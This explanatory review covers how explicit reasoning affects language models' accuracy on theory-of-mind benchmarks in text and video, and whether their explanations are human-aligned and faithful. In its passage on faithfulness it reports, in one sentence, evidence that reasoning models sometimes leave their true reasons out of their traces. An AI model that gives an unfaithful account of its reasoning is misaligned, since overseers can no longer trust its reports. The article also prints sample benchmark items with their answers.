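# Explicit reasoning in social and theory-of-mind tasks: its effect on accuracy in text and video, and how well model explanations match human ones

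## What the tests measure and what counts as explicit reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to use this to predict or explain what they do. People infer what someone believes from what that person says, does and has been able to see. Psychologists have tested this ability in children for decades, and AI researchers have more recently put the same kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has improved their results in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether this also helps with questions about people. The answer depends on what a test measures and on what a researcher means by adding reasoning.

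### A false-belief story

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which a character holds an outdated belief and the solver must answer based on that belief rather than the facts. According to Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?*, children usually begin to pass these tasks between the ages of three and five, and pass the harder, nested versions at around six or seven.

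*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story that shows how the nesting works. Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla, who got no chocolate, moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Later, while both children are away, their mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand.

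| Event | Where the chocolate is now | What Murat knows of it | What Ayla knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat puts the chocolate away | Drawer | He did it himself | She was in the room |
| Ayla moves it | Toy box | He saw her through the window | She did it, and believes nobody saw |
| Their mother moves it | TV stand | Nothing | Nothing |

Belief order is the number of nested mental states in a question. "Where is the chocolate?" has order zero because it concerns only the facts, and the answer is the TV stand. "Where will Murat look for it?" has order one. Murat saw Ayla move the chocolate but didn't see his mother move it again, so the answer is the toy box. "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" has order two, and the answer is the drawer, because Ayla thinks Murat left before she moved the chocolate.

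The mother's part in the story adds a third location, so each wrong answer points to a different mistake. Without her, the chocolate would stay in the toy box, and "toy box" would be the right answer to both the zero-order and first-order questions. If a child then said "toy box" to the question about Ayla, an experimenter could not tell whether the child was reporting where the chocolate was or where Murat believed it was.

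### Text tests and video tests

A text test gives the solver a short story or dialogue, a question, and usually a list of possible answers. The text contains all the information the solver needs. The simplest stories explicitly describe who was in the room and when they left, so the main difficulty is keeping track of this. Three text tests are common in research on reasoning, and they are hard in different ways.

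*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models track nested beliefs. Its program-generated stories follow five characters who enter a room, move an object or leave it alone, and go out one by one. Each story comes with five questions, one for each order from zero to four. One fourth-order question is "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?" In half of the stories, some characters also make false claims about the object, in public or in private. To ensure that each question has a definite answer, the prompt includes rules about trust, such as that a character tends to believe someone who left the room later. He and colleagues report both ordinary accuracy and joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about that story right.

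Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 questions in *ToMBench* by hand, in Chinese and English. The benchmark is broad rather than deep, covering eight tasks from psychology and 31 abilities, including recognising a hint, a white lie or a tactless remark. In one item, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The solver first picks the emotion Mike is likely to show, which is pride. In a follow-up question, Mike feels guilty instead, and the solver picks the reason: he made a serious mistake during the competition and worries that others will find out.

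*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from conversations between two characters played by language models. The characters have their own goals and personalities, and each model writes down a private thought before every line of dialogue. *ToMATO* removes these thoughts from the transcripts and uses them as the answers to 5,400 questions on 753 conversations, covering first- and second-order beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other moments, so a solver cannot just pick the one that sounds most like that character. The answer key records what a model wrote while playing a part, which may differ from what a person in that situation would think.

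A video test, or social video question answering, gives the solver a clip of people interacting and asks about their relations, feelings, intentions or likely actions. It requires a multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input. No narrator says who noticed what, so the solver has to pick that up from faces, gestures, tone of voice and timing before reasoning about it. The text tests leave this step out by design. ToMBench and ToMATO both drop the "percepts" category from the psychological framework they follow, ToMBench because that category requires visual cues.

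Social-IQ 2.0, a widely used example, has more than 1,000 one-minute clips and over 6,000 multiple-choice questions, according to CMU MultiComp Lab's *Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023). The clips come from YouTube, films and the inside of cars, and each has an audio track and a transcript. Counts differ between papers, and some clips disappear from YouTube over time. *Listen Then See* (Agrawal, Samudio Lezcano and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,400 videos and 8,076 questions. It also includes two sample questions. One is about how a man in a gray sweater feels. The correct answer is that he feels remorseful because he is apologising, and one of the wrong answers is that he feels indifferent because he is apologising. The other is about whether a woman is stressed, and two of the four options are yes, differing only in whether the cause is lack of sleep or uncertainty. Unlike HiToM, where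 rules determine the correct answers, Social-IQ 2.0 relies on the judgement of the people who annotated the clips.

### Chance level

All four tests are multiple choice, so a solver can get some answers right by guessing. The average score from blind guessing, called chance level, is one divided by the number of options.

| Test | Material | Options per question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
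| HiToM | Generated stories | 15 | 6.7% |
| ToMBench | Handwritten stories | 2 for yes/no questions, 4 for explanatory ones | 50% or 25% |
| ToMATO | Dialogues between role-playing models | 4 | 25% |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | Video clips | 4 | 25% |

The figure of 15 for HiToM comes from *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026). The number of options changes what a score means. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers when there are two options, 47% when there are four, and 57% when there are fifteen. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare results across tests, and a five-point gain reflects a larger increase in the share of answers known on a two-option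 test than on a fifteen-option one.

A model can also beat blind guessing without understanding anyone. In the sample HiToM item that He and colleagues print, the story mentions only three of the fifteen containers listed as options, so a model that guesses among those three will be right one time in three. On ToMATO, Shinoda and colleagues tested a baseline that uses only word overlap, and it scored 40.8% on first-order beliefs, where chance is 25%. Answer options can carry other clues too, and *DeSIQ* (2023) studies biases in the Social-IQ datasets. A score slightly above chance may reflect only such clues.

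### Three ways of adding reasoning

Researchers test whether reasoning helps by comparing answers given with and without it. They do this in three ways, some more informative than others.

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, often just by telling it to think step by step. Researchers test the effect by giving the same model the same question with and without this instruction. The steps can influence the answer only if they come before it, because a language model produces text from left to right. In their HiToM prompt, He and colleagues include the words "Think step-by-step" but then tell the model to give the answer first and explain it afterwards. Results from such a prompt are therefore weak evidence on whether working through the steps first would have helped.

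A thinking mode is a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off in the same model. With the mode on, the model writes a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench, and runs two sizes of the Qwen3 model in both modes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) runs Claude in both modes. Some models can't turn reasoning off but let the user vary the reasoning budget, the amount of text the model may generate while reasoning. The user sets an effort level or cuts the trace off after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Researchers can then compare more reasoning with less in the same model.

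The remaining way to test the effect of reasoning is to compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Gong and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. Even two models from the same company have different weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and they may also differ in size, training data and how recent that data is. If o3 scores higher than GPT-4o, the cause could be reasoning or any of these other differences. De Haan and colleagues point out that when a model always reasons, it is hard to link its performance to the reasoning, because there is no version without reasoning to compare it with.

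Only switching explicit reasoning on or off with a prompt or a thinking mode holds the model constant. Even this comparison measures only what writing the steps adds in that particular model, and not what reasoning training adds. Turning the mode off removes the written steps, but it does not undo the training that taught the model to produce them, and that training may also have changed the answers it gives without them.

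Another limit is that most published tests used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the failures they report may no longer hold for the best current systems. In June 2023, He and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Gong and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a paper from October 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested the small models Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B.

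### Three outcomes

Most studies report accuracy, or how often a model's answers are correct. When a model writes out its reasoning, the explanation can also be judged on whether it is human-aligned and whether it is faithful. A human-aligned explanation cites the evidence and reasons people cite for the same judgement, and a faithful one reflects what actually produced the answer. A response can have some of these properties without the others, as the chocolate story shows. In that story, the correct answer to the question "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" is the drawer.

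A model might correctly answer "the drawer" and explain that the drawer is the first place the story mentions. Hardly anyone would give that reason, but the explanation is faithful if the model does pick whichever place comes first.

Another model might answer "the drawer" and explain that Ayla did not notice Murat at the window, so she assumes he expects the chocolate where he left it. A person would give the same reason. But the model may have chosen the drawer only because the original hiding place was the answer in hundreds of similar stories it was trained on. If so, its answer is correct but its explanation is not faithful.

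A wrong answer can also come with sensible reasons. A model might answer "the toy box" and give as its reason that Murat saw Ayla put the chocolate there. That reason is true and explains where Murat will look, but the model has answered the first-order question instead of the second-order one. Its explanation may still accurately describe how it reached its answer.

Multiple-choice scoring cannot distinguish between the two models that said "the drawer". *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this criticism of ToMBench, noting that it is hard to determine whether a model understood the question when only the final option counts. Most video benchmarks also treat accuracy as a stand-in for social reasoning, as *Social Caption* (2026) notes. Social Genome is an exception because it examines the reasoning traces. The Social-IQ 2.0 question about the stressed woman partly tests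 reasons, since the solver must choose a cause as well as a feeling, but choosing a reason from a list is easier than producing one.

To judge whether an explanation is human-aligned, researchers need human explanations to compare it with or human raters to assess it. Faithfulness is harder to check, because agreement with people is no evidence of it. A reasoning trace is not conclusive evidence, since de Haan and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models sometimes leave their true reasons out of it. Some companies also show users only a summary of the trace. GPT-5's summaries left out so much that de Haan and colleagues had to ask the model for its reasons in a follow-up question, which again produces an explanation after the fact.

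Changing the detail that the explanation relies on is a partial check of its accuracy. Suppose Ayla looks up and waves to Murat through the window. She now knows that he saw her, so the correct answer changes from the drawer to the toy box. If the model's answer is still "the drawer", its original answer probably didn't depend on what Ayla noticed. If the answer changes to "the toy box", it does depend on that detail, though the rest of the stated reasoning could still be inaccurate.

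## How written steps help models track beliefs in text

The chocolate story is short enough to follow in one reading. With more people and more moves, it gets harder to keep track of who saw what, and written steps can help. Each new piece of text a model writes can draw on everything already written. If the model first writes that Liam left before the radish moved, it can use that sentence when it reaches the question, whereas answering at once means working out what every character knows without any notes.

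### A table of who saw what

In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) discuss a radish story from ToMi, a benchmark of short template stories. The version here adds a second move. Liam, Jackson and Owen are in a front yard, and the radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Then Jackson leaves, and Owen moves it to a basket. Everyone in the yard, and nobody else, sees what happens there.

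| Event | Where the radish is now | Liam | Jackson | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radish is in the crate | Crate | Saw | Saw | Saw |
| Liam leaves; Owen moves it | Bottle | Did not see | Saw | Did it |
| Jackson leaves; Owen moves it again | Basket | Did not see | Did not see | Did it |
| Belief at the end | | Crate | Bottle | Basket |

To answer a first-order question, the solver reads down one character's column to the last location that character saw. A second-order question, such as "Where does Jackson think Liam will look?", requires two columns because the answer depends on the locations both characters saw. Jackson saw the radish in the crate and then in the bottle, but he knows Liam had left by the time Owen moved it, so the answer is the crate.

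Let *W*(A) be the set of placements that A witnessed. The answer to "Where does A think B thinks the radish is?" is the latest placement in *W*(A) ∩ *W*(B). This shortcut works only if the witnesses know about each other. In the chocolate story, Murat and Ayla both saw the chocolate go into the toy box, so the shortcut gives "toy box". The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla did not know Murat was watching.

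A common mistake is to update a character's belief after an event the character never saw. Suppose a model writes, after the first move, that the radish is in the bottle and so Liam thinks it is there. It will then give the wrong answer to the questions about Liam and about what Jackson thinks Liam will do. Written steps make such a mistake visible, but the model also bases later steps on it.

Jeon and Lee tested how much the "did not see" entries matter. They used a version of ToMi that records who perceived each event, and marked every event the character had missed with the words "does not know that". Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially in every model they tried. It did not fall on true-belief questions, in which the character did see the move. The models could use this information when it was given to them, so part of their difficulty was in working out what the character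 had missed.

A solver can fill in much of such a table without understanding people. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on belief tasks, reports that a simple rule answers 95% of HiToM questions. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) translates stories into a formal planning language, then uses a program to check each action and list the resulting state of the world. On three benchmarks, this method performs within 10% of several more elaborate theory-of-mind methods. Gains on such tests may therefore come from better record-keeping.

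### Claude with thinking on and off

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues published results from four tests, some of which require more than tracking an object. They tested Claude, GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, and ran Claude a second time with thinking off.

The Sally-Anne test is the classic false-belief task, used here with three first-order and three second-order stories. Strange Stories asks why a character said something that may not be literally true, and covers lies, pretence, jokes, white lies, misunderstandings, sarcasm and double bluffs. Imposing Memory uses longer stories with true-or-false questions, some about nested mental states and some about plain facts. The fourth test changes a small detail in familiar false-belief stories so that the answer is different. Tomer Ullman introduced such changes in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations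 to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) and found that GPT-3.5 often failed them. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, because Ullman's might have been in newer models' training data.

A response earned two points if both the answer and the reasoning were right. It earned one point if the reasoning was nearly right, or if the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table shows these points as percentages, averaged over the categories of each test. For the altered stories, it shows the total score on 14 questions, each worth at most one point.

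| Model | Sally-Anne, first order | Sally-Anne, second order | Strange Stories | Imposing Memory | Altered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 10 of 14 |
| Claude, thinking off | 100% | 100% | 95% | 92% | 7 of 14 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 9.5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 9 of 14 |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | 67% | 98% | 94% | 9 of 14 |

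Only the two Claude rows compare the same model with and without thinking. Thinking made no difference on the Sally-Anne test, where Claude already had a perfect score, and no overall difference on Strange Stories. It helped somewhat on Imposing Memory, which requires comparing a claim with many details of a long story, and it helped most on the altered stories.

In one altered story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys and pointed out that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. With thinking on, it gave the right answer in its first reply.

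De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of ability. Claude's scores fit this conclusion. Thinking raised its score on six of the 14 altered questions, and it had already earned half credit on all six without thinking. On the four questions where it scored zero without thinking, it still scored zero with thinking.

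This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from 14 questions and one model, and half credit could depend on the follow-up question. Asking "why?" lets the model write out reasoning after all, and may hint that its first answer was wrong. A better test would ask a model without reasoning training the same question many times and check whether it ever answers correctly. De Haan and colleagues recommend this kind of test for future work.

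Claude failed the same four questions in both modes. They come from two stories, and no other model got full credit on them either. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he should look on the suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the chest as the answer. In the other story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium.

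De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these stories requires picturing the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that models that learn only from language have never seen a transparent bag. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude and GPT-5 also accept images. Both also solved a story about a see-through shoe box, which states that "you can see what is inside". In the flower stories, the reader has to infer this. They also say that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, which may push a reader towards the false-belief answer. Without human scores on these two stories, it is hard to tell how many people would make the same mistake.

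### Ten alterations, with and without steps

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, studied alterations more systematically. They wrote seven basic scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each. This gave 1,088 questions, including control questions such as what is really in the container. They tested six open models, released in 2023 and 2024, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions.

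| Alteration | Example | Without steps | With steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A closed bag of sweets has the label "vegetables" | 67.2% | 89.6% | +22.4 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% | +25.0 |
| Unrelated information | The story mentions other objects nearby | 66.7% | 78.6% | +11.9 |
| Another person's belief | The question is about a different character | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 |
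| Transparent container | Esther can see into the bag | 38.9% | 43.5% | +4.6 |
| Late label | Charlie filled the box himself | 45.9% | 50.4% | +4.5 |
| Past pattern | The bag has always contained sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% | +1.1 |
| Uninformative label | Charlie cannot read | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8.3 |
| Changed preposition | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% | −8.8 |
| Automatic change | Charlie does not know that green mangos turn red | 55.7% | 43.6% | −12.1 |
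| Conclusion from sentiment | A gift comes from parents who know what Esther likes | 37.6% | 25.5% | −12.1 |

Written steps greatly improved accuracy on the unaltered stories but lowered average accuracy on four of the ten alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that steps do harm when an early detail, such as Charlie being unable to read, should change how the model treats everything after it. That detail may carry less weight as the model writes more. Steps also lowered accuracy on many of the control questions. Across all questions, four of the six models did slightly worse with steps.

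The effect of written steps varied by model, which the averages don't show. Llama 3 70B, the most accurate of the six models overall, did not lose accuracy on any of the ten alterations and gained on six. The losses came from the other models. Written steps may therefore become less likely to reduce accuracy as models improve, although one model is not enough to establish this.

The individual scores are also very uncertain, because each is based on only about 6 to 14 false-belief questions. Llama 3's rise from 25% to 37.5% on uninformative labels amounts to one more correct answer out of eight. The 95% confidence interval for the 25% score runs from 7% to 60%.

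To check the steps, Nickel and colleagues labelled every sentence in every story with what the character should believe at that point. In one story, Esther finds a gift box, shakes it and feels small pieces inside, so the label is still "unknown". According to the attached card, her parents chose the gift and have no doubt that it will please her. The story then mentions that she once told them the only sweets she enjoys are chocolate truffles. From that sentence on, the correct label is "chocolate truffles", even though the box contains licorice.

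A model's chain is valid if it goes through these beliefs in the right order and ends on the right one. It may skip repeats, so "unknown, truffles" is valid. "Unknown, licorice, truffles" is not valid, even though the final answer is right, because Esther never believed the box held licorice.

Models were more likely to answer correctly when their reasoning chain was valid, with correlations ranging from 0.31 for Yi 34B to 0.58 for Llama 3 70B. Nickel and colleagues take this as evidence that the answers are mostly faithful to the steps. The correlation could also arise because hard stories lead to both invalid chains and wrong answers. Mixtral improved with chain-of-thought prompting even when its chains were wrong, so something other than sound reasoning must have helped it.

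The models also had to list a belief after each sentence in JSON, a rigid data format, rather than reason freely. Jeon and Lee cite evidence that strict output formats can impair a model's reasoning, so the format may account for some of the losses.

### Filtering the story to what a character knows

General instructions to think step by step leave it to the model to decide which steps to write. Their effect on theory-of-mind tests is mixed, as *Mind the Perspective* (2026) notes, although Gong and colleagues found that they improved the results of models without reasoning training. Perspective-taking prompts tell the model more precisely what to do. The best-known one, SimToM, has two stages:

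1. The model receives the story and a character's name, and removes every event the character does not know about.
2. The model receives only the filtered story and answers the question from it.

A related method, PercepToM, first has the model list who perceived each event, then uses that list to filter the story. With either method, once the filter removes an event that a character did not perceive, that event cannot mislead the model.

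These methods date from 2023 and 2024, but Jeon and Lee retested them in 2026 on several models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used false-belief questions from ToMi, BigToM and FANToM. BigToM's stories are more natural than ToMi's, and FANToM uses group conversations that people leave and rejoin.

| Method | Qwen3: BigToM | Qwen3: ToMi | Qwen3: FANToM | Gemma 3: BigToM | Gemma 3: ToMi | Gemma 3: FANToM |
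|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.3% | 62.3% | 28.7% | 75.8% | 56.7% | 20.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 73.3% | 72.0% | 59.9% | 80.3% | 53.8% | 29.5% |
| SimToM | 74.3% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 60.6% |
| PercepToM | 63.0% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 82.8% | 79.1% | 52.4% |
| PICTURE | 95.0% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 93.1% | 86.3% | 62.8% |

Plain chain-of-thought beat direct answers in five of the six columns, and SimToM beat chain-of-thought in five of six. With filtering, a mistake in the first stage is hard to repair in the second. Jeon and Lee examined 50 ToMi questions that the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered with SimToM. In 18% of cases, the model had kept an event the character did not know about, and in 30% it had removed one the character did know about. In the original radish story, it kept only Liam's arrival and departure. This removed the sentence that put the radish in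 the crate, and the model answered "bottle".

Jeon and Lee's own method, PICTURE, keeps the whole story and prompts the model to state what the character does and does not know, then think step by step. On the same 50 questions, the two kinds of mistake fell to 2% and 6%. Adding a filtering stage after these written steps lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on FANToM's false-belief questions from 58.1% to 34.6%. Writing "Liam does not know about this event" seems to work better than deleting the event.

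The benefit is smaller when a question does not depend on who saw what. On ToMBench questions about intentions, desires and non-literal remarks, plain chain-of-thought changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and PICTURE raised it by 1.9 to 5.6 points over direct answers.

Reasoning models sometimes take a character's perspective without being told to. De Haan and colleagues found that Claude, in its reasoning summary, separated what Hannah believed about Ama's thoughts from what the story revealed about Ama herself. This may be one reason a thinking mode helps with long stories.

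### Weighing several hypotheses

A filter works when the story makes clear who saw what. It is less useful when the solver has to infer a goal from someone's behaviour, since several goals may fit. For such cases, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, developed thought tracing. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses and revising them as evidence arrives. The guesses here are sentences about a character's mental state, and a language model carries out every step:

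1. It labels each sentence of the story as an action by the character or as a description of the situation, and notes what the character perceived.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking, each with a weight of one quarter.
3. At the next point in the story, it updates each hypothesis in light of what has happened.
4. If the character acts, it rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings become the new weights, scaled to add up to one.
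5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, which drops weak hypotheses and duplicates strong ones. If the hypotheses have become too similar, it rephrases them.
6. At the end, it writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses for each point in the story.

Suppose David opens a stove, sees object H inside, closes the stove and opens a cabinet. The hypothesis that he wants something he has not yet found might get a likelihood of 0.9, two vaguer hypotheses 0.5 and 0.3, and the hypothesis that he wants H only 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives weights of 0.50, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.06. The effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*², is a standard measure of how evenly the weight is spread. It is 4 when all four weights are equal and about 2.8 here. The algorithm draws a new set of hypotheses when it falls below a chosen threshold.

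The model traces these thoughts without access to the test question. It then answers using the story with the summaries inserted, either directly or with chain-of-thought prompting. Kim and colleagues compared this method with ordinary models and with the reasoning models of the time. Their tests included ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi's template stories, and the text-only version of MMToM-QA, which covers the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home. On FANToM, a conversation counts as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

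| Model and method | ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | ParaphrasedToMi, true belief | FANToM, all questions right | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 76.0% | 58.0% | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, thought tracing | 84.5% | 67.5% | 41.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, both | 83.0% | 65.5% | 54.7% | 69.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 37.9% | 76.5% |
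| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% | 49.0% |

With thought tracing, GPT-4o had a higher average on ParaphrasedToMi than any of the reasoning models, and it did better than the three in the table on FANToM. On MMToM-QA, o1 remained ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the method outperforms leading reasoning models across several benchmarks, which is true of most of these comparisons but not of the one with o1 on MMToM-QA. In Kim and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47% to 44% on MMToM-QA when it used thought tracing alone, although they write that the method improves every model on every benchmark.

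The two ParaphrasedToMi columns give only mixed support to the idea that reasoning makes models more robust. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were almost perfect on false-belief questions but did far worse than plain GPT-4o on true-belief ones, which should be easier. A solver that always named the object's first location would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true beliefs, and o3-mini's results lean toward that pattern. These models may have learned to answer as if there were a false belief whenever an object moves. Chain-of-thought prompting shifted GPT-4o the same way, though less strongly. De Haan and colleagues cite these benchmark results in support of their conclusion, but although accuracy on the reworded stories rose overall, it fell substantially on true-belief questions.

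Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to find out which ones mattered. Without the notes on what the character perceived, GPT-4o scored 16.2 points lower on ParaphrasedToMi and 17.0 points lower on FANToM. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered its score by only 4.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and not at all on FANToM. As in Jeon and Lee's experiment, working out who perceived what mattered most. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, removing the weights lowered the score by about as much on ParaphrasedToMi and by 9 points on MMToM-QA.

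Models using thought tracing still make mistakes about goals. When a character repeatedly came across an object and left it alone, the models often identified it as the object the character wanted, whereas people would usually infer that the character did not want it.

### FANToM on newer models

The scores above come from older models. In 2026, Lukas Frei reran FANToM on newer ones, using a sample of 174 of its 870 question sets. Under the strict score, which requires every theory-of-mind question in a set to be right, GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5%.

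With 174 sets, sampling error alone is about seven points either way, so the gap to humans is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Frei also used a language model to grade answers instead of the original automatic scoring, while the human score comes from the original study. The rerun measures progress between generations of models. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from written steps because it does not compare answers with and without reasoning.

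Some of the remaining errors are the kind the radish table is meant to prevent. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. In another, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake. It left out Cash, who had heard the relevant remark, because he had not explicitly confirmed what he knew. The models did better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, a task that requires checking every person's column.

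Other errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Elena hears about Collin's New Year's Eve tradition and leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina does not know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena. Frei suggests that such benchmarks may also need to assess a model's reasoning, since an equally valid reading of the conversation can lead to a different answer.

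## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy in text

Written steps help models keep track of who saw what, and de Haan and colleagues found that thinking made Claude's answers more robust. In early 2026, Gong and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps more. They found that reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones, with errors concentrated in the longest responses, and concluded that long reasoning lowers accuracy on questions about other minds. Their data support part of this conclusion, but their limit on response length may have caused some of the errors.

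### Nine models in five pairs

Gong and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same developer, one with reasoning and one without. GPT-4o appears in two pairs because OpenAI had two reasoning models to compare it with. Only the Qwen3 pairs compare the same weights with thinking turned off and on.

| Pair (without → with reasoning) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
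| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Accuracy was higher with reasoning in all five pairings on ToMBench, two of five on HiToM, and none of the five on ToMATO, where it was always lower. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If the ToMATO scores cover all 5,400 questions, sampling error is about one point either way, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on the same test are too large to be due to chance.

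The gains on ToMBench came mainly from questions about beliefs, on which Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 83.3% with thinking on. Its accuracy on desires, emotions, intentions and non-literal remarks rose by less than three points each, and on knowledge it fell from 55.5% to 47.9%. On ToMATO, the model's losses were largest on second-order questions. Thinking left its accuracy on first-order beliefs almost unchanged but lowered it on second-order beliefs from 59.5% to 49.3%.

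### Accuracy by belief order

The effect of nesting is clearest on HiToM, which has the most deeply nested questions of the three tests.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 73.1% | 46.0% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
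| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 84.6% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 85.0% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

At orders zero and one, the reasoning model scored higher in every pair, though sometimes by less than a point. From the second order on, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, while o3 and Qwen3-32B with thinking still scored higher.

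The widest gap is on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%. Much of this gap comes from DeepSeek-V3's accuracy hardly changing between the first order and the fourth, which is unusual for a model without reasoning training. *AutoToM* (2025) also reports HiToM results by order, with fourth-order scores of 25% for GPT-4o and 37.5% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

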